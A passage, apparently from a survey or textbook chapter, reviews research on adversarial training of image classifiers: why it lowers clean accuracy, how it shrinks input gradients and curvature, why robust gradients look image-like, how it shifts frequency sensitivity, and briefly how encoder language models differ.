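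Limited capacity is harder to defend as an explanation for large networks. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a PGD-trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The network was complex enough to be robust on the images it had seen, though robustness on all images might still require a more complex function.

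### Do the training methods fall short?

Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the lost accuracy, mainly because the resulting networks generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images was 6 points after standard training and 16 after PGD training. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. The standard network had 93.8% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered only a small part of the loss. Having too few training images would also be expected to produce a large gap between training and test accuracy, so these results don't show that the training method is the cause.

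*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a clearer example of training failing. In its synthetic task, some inputs predict the label through a simple pattern and others through a more complex one. At large perturbation budgets, a classifier must use both kinds of input to be fully robust, but adversarial training produced networks that did no better than guessing.

Standard training can also create weaknesses that the data do not require. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. These pixels carry no information about the class, yet clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. A PGD attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, but resetting the added pixels to their constant after the attack brought it back to 88.11%, so most of the damage depended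 on changes to pixels that a classifier could safely ignore.

The experiment does not support Bai and colleagues' interpretation of this as a tradeoff for higher accuracy. The network without added pixels had only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness to lose. They did not use adversarial training, and their attacker did not know about the reset. An attacker who knew about it could target only the original pixels.

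### How far does the best robust boundary move?

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, removed the limits on both data and classifier by considering two classes with known distributions and allowing any decision boundary. The most robust boundary then lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary with the best clean accuracy. If the clean boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Both results assume that the difference between the class densities grows steadily with distance from the clean boundary.

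An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this is about 0.999 at ε = 8/255, so the bound hardly shrinks with the budget. The powers of ε in the new bounds don't depend on d, but the constants do. In the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to d, and d × ε is about 96 for CIFAR-10 at the same budget, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. The bound therefore places no real limit on an image classifier unless the remaining factor is tiny.

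The theorem is about the distance between boundaries, which can differ greatly from the change in error rate. In the earlier example with unequal class sizes, the best threshold moved by more than the standard deviation of either class, but clean accuracy fell by only 1.9 points because few inputs lay between the old and new thresholds. When many inputs lie near the boundary, a much smaller move could change more predictions.

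Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Even the weaker √ε guarantee requires more than about 1/ε^(1.5d) samples. At ε = 8/255, that is over 10²² samples for d = 10 and roughly 10^6,900 for CIFAR-10 images. A training set need not be this large to produce a good robust classifier, but the theorem doesn't apply to real training sets because they are far smaller.

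### A recent attempt to lower the cost

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change the network's prediction. Weakening the perturbations on these images during PGD training barely changed the final robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other images seriously harmed robustness.

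Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller perturbation for images near the boundary. It also penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of two attacked versions of an image differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. The table compares RAAT with their own PGD training, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD: clean | RAAT: clean | PGD: AutoAttack | RAAT: AutoAttack |
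|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% | 59.89% | 27.27% | 27.81% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 0.5 to 1 point. Clean accuracy rose by up to two points on the smaller network and barely rose on the larger one. The standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a gap of about seven points remains.

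### Telling the explanations apart

Too few images, too simple a classifier and a poor training method can all contribute to the loss of accuracy at the same time. Nakkiran notes that these causes overlap, since gradient descent might settle on networks that are too simple even when better ones are available. With any of the three, a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as a standard one could still exist. If the classes inherently conflict at a given perturbation budget, no such classifier exists for that budget, though the unavoidable loss could be small and accompany a larger avoidable one.

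To test whether robustness and accuracy inherently conflict, researchers would have to increase the number of images and the size of the network together, and train the standard network on the same images. A gap in clean accuracy that levelled off above zero would suggest a conflict, while one that kept shrinking towards zero would be evidence against it. A gap that widened for a while would be weak evidence either way, given what Chen and colleagues proved.

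Accuracy on attacked training images helps show whether a network lacks capacity or training data. A network that is too simple fails even on these images, as the tiny MNIST networks did. If the network has too few training examples, it classifies these images correctly but fails on attacked images it hasn't seen, as happens on CIFAR-10.

Testing whether the training method causes the accuracy loss requires keeping the images and the architecture fixed. RAAT is close to such a test, and it recovered less than one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while 500,000 extra images reduced the loss by 3.3 points. So far, the shortage of images is the best-supported cause of the loss on CIFAR-10, but it has not accounted for all of it.

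## How much does it shrink gradients and curvature?

Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers have input gradients roughly 50 to 100 times smaller than standard classifiers of the same architecture. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) averaged the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 validation images for several public models. The average was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for a robust one. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, it was 3,892 for the standard model and 37 for the robust one. The robust Swin-B's gradient norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

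### Small attacks and the gradient penalty

By the dual-norm rule, the strongest small attack in the ℓ∞ norm raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. The PGD training objective at one image is therefore approximately

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the matching result for training on an equal mix of clean and altered images, where the penalty has weight ε/2. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty falls on ‖g‖₂ instead. (Roth and colleagues link adversarial training to the Jacobian's largest singular value.) As in the exact linear solution, this penalty fades on images that the network classifies correctly with confidence.

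To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. At matching strengths, the methods produced nearly the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack could change each pixel value by only about 1.3 brightness levels (0.5% of the range), while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is eight.

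The linear approximation leaves out a curvature term that grows with ε², so doubling ε doubles the effect of the gradient but quadruples that of curvature. In a second experiment, with attacks of only a fifth of a brightness level, the gradients around an image were about twice as large as the gradient at the image, so the loss rose about twice as much as the linear approximation predicts.

### Larger images have larger gradients

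In their second experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether vulnerability still grows as √d after training, as they had proved it does in untrained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They kept the number of network parameters the same for each size and stretched the filters to cover the same part of the picture.

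After standard training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d. The largest images had 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so this scaling predicts a norm eight times as large. Clean accuracy was the same at every size.

PGD training slowed the growth. Strong enough training nearly stopped it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the same strength. At any given accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk each image back to 32 pixels. But PGD training does more than discard resolution, because on real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes it gave a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability with the full images than with reduced copies.

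Small gradients on the training images did not carry over fully to test images. Even without PGD training, the average gradient on training images kept falling after about 50 epochs and no longer depended on image size. On test images, the average gradient rose over the same period and scaled with √d, where d is the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their untrained behaviour away from the training images. They found that PGD training did not remove the gap between training and test gradients.

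The network's confidence may explain part of it. The loss gradient nearly vanishes on training images the network classifies correctly with near certainty, but not on test images it gets confidently wrong. In lightly regularised networks, the test loss rose while the error rate kept falling over the same epochs. A growing number of confident mistakes would have this effect if the other predictions were improving.

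### Penalising the gradient directly

If small gradients account for most of the robustness, penalizing large gradients should make a network robust without training it on attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a standard Swin-B on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on ‖g‖₁. The table compares this method with three-step PGD training from the same kind of starting point, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

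| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but cost about 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The gap to PGD training widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty controls only the first-order part of the attack. (The PGD model trained at 4/255 throughout. Training it at the smaller budgets might have widened the gap there.)

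Earlier attempts at gradient penalties did poorly on ImageNet mainly because of the activation function, ReLU. The input gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty on it. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 16.9% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLU, but 60.3% and 30.0% with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. With PGD training, switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6% to 32.6%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used ReLU without this failure, but in small networks and against much weaker attacks.

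An activation function can also be too smooth. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation's maximum second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, under three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10. For SiLU, another common smooth function, it is only 0.5. They trained only once per setting, and their explanation concerns the loss's curvature with respect to the weights rather than the input.

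The penalty shrank the gradients and also made the loss much flatter, so some of the 92% of robust accuracy that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute to small gradients may be due to the flatter loss.

### Why a small gradient is not enough

The gradient describes the loss at a single point. If it changes quickly nearby, an attacker can start on level ground and still reach a high loss within the budget. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, measures this change:

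L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Suppose the loss has to rise by 0.6 before a two-class network changes its prediction, the gradient has length 0.5, and the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. If the loss were linear, the shortest successful ℓ2 perturbation would have length 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. With a curvature of 10, its length r solves 0.5r + 5r² = 0.6, which gives r = 0.3. Removing the gradient would raise r to only 0.35. Cutting the curvature to 1 with the gradient unchanged would raise r to 0.70.

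Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive the general version. If the loss is quadratic, must rise by c to change the prediction and has largest curvature ν, then

r ≥ (‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

The two sides are equal when the gradient points exactly along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for a standard network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

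### How much flatter the loss becomes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned standard ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples for 10 to 20 epochs and compared the Hessian's eigenvalues before and after. They did not train from scratch, and they generated the examples with DeepFool rather than PGD. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary. A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore measured how much the gradient changed over a small, finite step.

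Averaged over 100 test images, curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attack results are consistent with this, since one step lowers accuracy almost as much as twenty when the loss is nearly linear. At a budget of 4/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

The penalised Swin-B shows how closely gradient and curvature move together. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both on 3,200 clean images.

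| Training | Gradient length, ‖g‖₂ | Largest curvature | Curvature divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| PGD, three steps | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The standard network's figures are only rough because a few extreme images dominate its averages. The two robust networks have almost identical figures on clean images, although the PGD-trained one is 4.5 points more robust. As a clean image is moved the short distance to its attacked version, curvature rises much faster in the penalised network, along with the gradient and loss. PGD training includes points along that path but the penalty does not, which probably explains why the penalised network is less robust.

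### Training for flatness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether flattening the loss makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. They used a penalty called CURE, which penalises the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. It does not train on the loss at attacked images. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3% on ResNet-18 and to 41.4% on a wide residual network. The published figures for PGD training were 43.7% and 45.8%.

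Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from linearity over the whole budget. Their measure is the largest error that the linear estimate makes anywhere in the allowed set:

γ = max over δ in S of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|.

An attack δ within the budget can change the loss by at most |g · δ| + γ, so it can't raise the loss much if the gradient g and γ are both small.

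PGD training reduces γ only if the attack takes enough steps. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with one or two steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Going from four steps to sixteen raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The penalty in Qin and colleagues' method, LLR, combines γ with |g · δ| at the point where the linear estimate is worst. An ImageNet network trained this way with two-step searches reached 47.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. These accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images. Training took seven hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

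LLR also worked on CIFAR-10 without its gradient term, reaching 44.5% robust accuracy from γ alone. The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss, which curves as the scores change. If a small perturbation moves the scores a lot, the loss usually bends as well as rises. Qin and colleagues prove, up to an approximation error, that

|g · δ| ≤ √(2γ/p),

where p is the probability of the correct class. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the gradient can change the loss by at most about 0.15 within the budget. Making the loss linear therefore makes its gradient small too, and the gradient penalty on Swin-B reduced curvature. Neither kind of experiment can assign separate shares of the robustness to small gradients and to low curvature.

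### Flat or masked?

A small gradient at the image can also be a sign of gradient masking, as it is in the networks trained with one or two PGD steps, whose large γ reveals the masking. A small γ is weaker evidence that masking is absent, because Qin and colleagues searched for the worst point by following gradients.

Attacks that do not use the network's own gradients are a better check for perturbations that PGD misses. A gradient-free attack left the CURE-trained wide network with 44.5% accuracy, more than the 41.1% left by PGD, so PGD was not missing easy perturbations. For the penalised Swin-B, the 51.58% accuracy already includes AutoAttack's gradient-free component. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the Swin-B with perturbations made for the PGD-trained network, which left 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% for PGD on the Swin-B itself. If the Swin-B's gradients had kept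 PGD from finding harmful perturbations, the ones made for the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

PGD training may itself cause some masking. When Qin and colleagues moved from a weaker to a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost 5.6 points of accuracy and the LLR network lost 2.2. CURE was less robust in their tests than in the original paper. Under their strongest attack, a CURE network had 37.6% accuracy and a PGD-trained one had 44.5%.

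### How far the linear estimate holds

A flatter loss does not make the linear estimate accurate across the whole budget. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) moved ImageNet images in random directions and recorded when the network's response first differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%. They measured the response in the embedding, the list of numbers that the final layer converts into scores.

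For a standard ResNet-50, the median distance was 0.23 brightness levels, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 after adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets up to 5. ℓ∞ budgets had more effect. At 4/255, the distance rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for ResNet-50, from 0.13 to 0.42 for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and from 0.23 to 0.77 for a small vision transformer. At 8/255, the distance for ResNet-50 fell to 0.09. All these distances are below one brightness level, while the ℓ∞ budgets allow each pixel value to change by up to four or eight levels.

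Adversarial training at the largest ℓ2 budget made the Jacobian's predicted squared response to a random perturbation about 1,700 times smaller, which corresponds to about 41 times less typical movement in the embedding. Part of this reduction could be rescaling, since a network can shrink its embedding and enlarge its final weights without changing any score.

The 10% tolerance is relative, so these results are compatible with a flatter loss. If training divides the gradient and curvature by the same factor, the linear estimate exceeds the tolerance at the same distance as before, but its absolute error there is smaller. In Swin-B, though, the loss's curvature fell far more than its gradient. The Swin-B study measured the loss in its most curved direction, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the embedding in random directions, and no experiment has compared both on the same networks.

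Farther from the image, the Jacobian greatly underestimates how strongly a robust network responds. In the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, random perturbations of 37 brightness levels moved the embedding about 26 times as far as the Jacobian predicted. For the standard network, the ratio never exceeded about 1.6. A perturbation of 37 levels is roughly 11 times the training budget, so training never included perturbations nearly that large.

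## Which input directions does a robust network still respond to?

PGD training changes the direction of the input gradient as well as its size. When plotted as an image, a standard network's gradient for a photograph of a dog looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient shows parts of the dog. Tsipras and colleagues first reported this. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) reports that later researchers used robust gradients to generate rough images by repeatedly changing pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. They also found image-like gradients in networks made robust with random noise, so PGD is not the only cause.

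### Alignment and the distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance between an image x and the gradient g of the predicted class's score. They defined alignment as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖₂.

This is the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g. Rescaling the gradient doesn't change it.

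For a linear classifier with two classes and b = 0, the alignment is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, so greater robustness requires greater alignment. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the class centre at (1, 0.3) is 0.33 from the standard classifier's boundary and 1.01 from the robust classifier's. Dividing these distances by the centre's length, 1.04, gives the cosine of the angle between the centre and each classifier's weight vector, which is 0.32 for the standard classifier and 0.97 for the robust one.

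A similar identity holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every score, so each score equals x · g exactly. Bias terms weaken this connection because they add a part to the score that x · g does not include.

Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained with a gradient penalty instead of PGD. On both MNIST and ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment levelled off among the most robust networks. But within a single ImageNet network, images farther from the boundary did not have visibly higher alignment. The median of x · g was close to zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Distance to the boundary therefore helps explain the average trend, but not why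 a particular gradient looks like its image.

Another weakness of the measure is that it changes if the pixel values are shifted or normalised differently. Black pixels with a value of zero also add nothing to the dot product, whatever the gradient is there.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a tiny part of the input space. Researchers often model natural images as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small perturbation to an image can then be split into two parts. The on-manifold part leads to another plausible image, such as one in which a dog's head is turned slightly. The off-manifold part is perpendicular to the surface and leads away from natural images.

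*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues from theory that the off-manifold perturbations needed to fool a standard network can become arbitrarily small as the input dimension grows relative to the manifold's dimension.

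Srinivas and colleagues attribute image-like gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the network responds less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Their first step is an identity. Of the expected squared change that small random noise causes in a score, the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for a share of

‖g_off‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²,

where g_off is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. If the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, this share is 16/25, or 64%. Cutting the off-manifold part to 1 lowers the share to 10%, and the gradient then lies almost entirely along the manifold.

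A norm budget applies to on- and off-manifold directions alike, so the identity doesn't explain why robust training would reduce off-manifold sensitivity more. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so removing it raises the classification loss, while removing off-manifold sensitivity does not. They support this argument with experiments but do not prove it for deep networks.

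The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or ℓ2 PGD, each at a range of strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images into fewer numbers and reconstructs them, was used to estimate the on-manifold directions. The experiments then compared how far the class probabilities moved under random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length.

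With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. Stronger training reduced the off-manifold response while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, the on-manifold response fell too, and clean accuracy dropped steeply with it. All three training methods followed this pattern.

Srinivas and colleagues measured how image-like the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates how to change the pixels to make an image more probable. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Networks trained with PGD on small ImageNet images showed the same rise and fall. A network with more image-like gradients is therefore not always more robust.

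These results depend on how well the autoencoder and the diffusion model represent natural images. The similarity measure, LPIPS, also relies on another image classifier, though earlier work found that LPIPS matches human judgments well.

### Do gradients mark the pixels that determine the label?

A gradient can resemble the object without showing which pixels matter for the classification. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

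For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For PGD-trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were mostly more useful, and their advantage grew with the perturbation budget used in training. The largest-gradient pixels were also more useful for small standard networks trained on SVHN.

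Nobody knows exactly which pixels determine the label in a photograph, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset where those pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked vertically in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the standard networks had large gradients in both blocks, while the robust networks had them only around the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients were also large only around the digit. Shah and colleagues call the large gradients in the block without the digit feature leakage, because the gradient for one image is also large where the digit appears in other images.

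A smaller classification problem from the same paper shows how leakage can occur. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and all the others are zero. Adding up the first five inputs classifies every example correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 for all five, even though four of them are zero in each example.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 can reduce the sum's margin of 1 by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which makes the sum give the wrong label. A network can withstand this attack by ignoring any input between −0.35 and 0.35, because the input that carries the label keeps a magnitude of at least 0.65 while the other four never exceed 0.35. On unaltered examples, this network's gradient is zero for every input except the one that carries the label.

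In Shah and colleagues' experiment on this problem, a standard network with one hidden layer had equal gradients on all five inputs, while the gradient of an adversarially trained one was clearly largest on the input that carried the label. A linear classifier cannot do this because its gradient is the same for every example. How adversarial training reduces leakage in deep networks is still an open question.

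### Sensitivity to different frequencies

We can also describe a perturbation as a sum of wave patterns. A gradual change in brightness across the whole image has a low frequency, while a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has a high frequency.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added noise of one frequency at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. The noise had an ℓ2 length of 4, more than twice the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. In a separate test, which used noise with a greater ℓ2 length restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained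 network's error rate was more than twice the standard network's.

Both networks were also tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage. The accuracies for damaged images are averaged over five severity levels.

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
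| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |

Noise and blur mostly alter high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones. Relative to clean images, fog lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the standard network's by only 6.3, which is strong evidence that the adversarially trained network is more sensitive to low frequencies. The contrast result is weaker evidence. The adversarially trained network was less accurate than the standard one on those images, but it was already nine points less accurate on clean images, and the change in contrast lowered its accuracy by less. However, Yin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast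 changes from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Successful PGD perturbations of the standard network were spread across all frequencies, while those of the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are. Yin and colleagues suggest that this shift may be why robust gradients look meaningful. Their suggestion is compatible with the manifold explanation, since strong high-frequency patterns are rare in natural images.

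But frequency alone does not predict robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog changes an image in a structured way that random noise doesn't reproduce.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a network's frequency sensitivity from the frequencies in its input gradient and found that it depends on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method.

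### Distance to the boundary in chosen directions

The noise experiments show how often a fixed perturbation causes an error. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, instead measured how far an image must move within a chosen band of frequencies before the prediction changes. They found the perturbation with a version of DeepFool restricted to that band and called its ℓ2 length the margin.

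Standard networks had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, while their margins on CIFAR-10 were more even across frequencies. Adversarial training increased the margins on all three datasets, most at high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues found that a standard ImageNet network is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their ImageNet map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which leaves out the highest ones, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with the ImageNet result.

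To check whether the pattern came from the data or the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained new networks on images with their low and high frequencies swapped. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, which now held the useful information. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It had very large margins at those frequencies and lost only about three points of accuracy on the original test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was only 27.45% accurate on the filtered images, so it had relied heavily on high-frequency patterns.

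The increase in high-frequency margins is surprising because the perturbations in CIFAR-10 adversarial training were mostly low-frequency. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations. Training therefore moved the boundary farther away in those directions without the attack having to push images across it.

In a synthetic problem with 100 inputs, moving the training points a few tenths along one direction changed the trained network's response to another. The first direction separates the classes with a straight boundary, and each class lies a distance s from that boundary. Along a second, perpendicular direction, the classes alternate in widely spaced bands. When s was below 0.2, the network relied on the bands and hardly responded to the first direction. When s was above 0.5, it used only the first direction, and its margin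 along the second became much larger.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works the same way, by shifting the training images slightly so that the network can no longer use some previously useful patterns. Their synthetic problem shows that this can happen, but not that it explains the whole increase in image classifiers' margins.

### Why language models may behave differently

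Unlike image classifiers, encoder language models such as BERT often keep or improve their clean accuracy under adversarial training. These models turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks like classification. Individual words can't change by tiny amounts, so the attack in training typically perturbs the numbers that represent the words.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, attribute the difference to whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold. They argue that off-manifold examples improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy, while on-manifold examples improve clean accuracy but add less robustness. Which kind an attack produces depends on the layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data there. When this number is much smaller than the layer's width,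 most directions lead off the manifold.

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), an earlier version of the study, compared three vision models, two encoder language models and three text-generating decoder models. It estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each data point and its two nearest neighbours. It measured how far adversarial examples left the manifold by approximating the data in each layer with a flat subspace and calculating the error of projecting the examples onto it.

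The early layers of the vision and decoder models had low relative intrinsic dimension, and adversarial examples were farthest off the manifold in those layers. Both patterns were reversed in the encoder models. Adversarial training normally perturbs the input or the first layer, so the theory correctly predicts a larger loss of clean accuracy in vision models.

The experiments with encoder models only partly support the theory. Perturbing the first layer raised clean accuracy in four of six combinations of model and dataset, but lowered it for both models on Yelp reviews. Under the theory, perturbing the last layer, where examples are farthest off the manifold, should improve robustness and lower clean accuracy. With BERT on Yelp, it raised average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks from 8.0% to 75.9%, but clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%.

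That experiment trained only the final classification layer and left the rest of BERT unchanged, which may have protected its clean accuracy. The comparison between vision and language models is also only a correlation across eight models, which differ in data, attacks and architecture as well as intrinsic dimension.

### When a robust network responds too little

A network can also be too insensitive. If a change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, the prediction should change too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied inputs where the prediction stays the same despite such a change, and called this failure excessive invariance.

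The norm of a change to an image is a poor measure of how much the change alters what the image shows. Suppose a change of size 0.3 can turn a 3 into a 5, while some meaningless patterns of size 0.4 leave it a 3. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 may still misclassify the 3 when one of these patterns is added, but a network that is fully robust up to 0.4 must keep predicting 3 even when the image clearly shows a 5.

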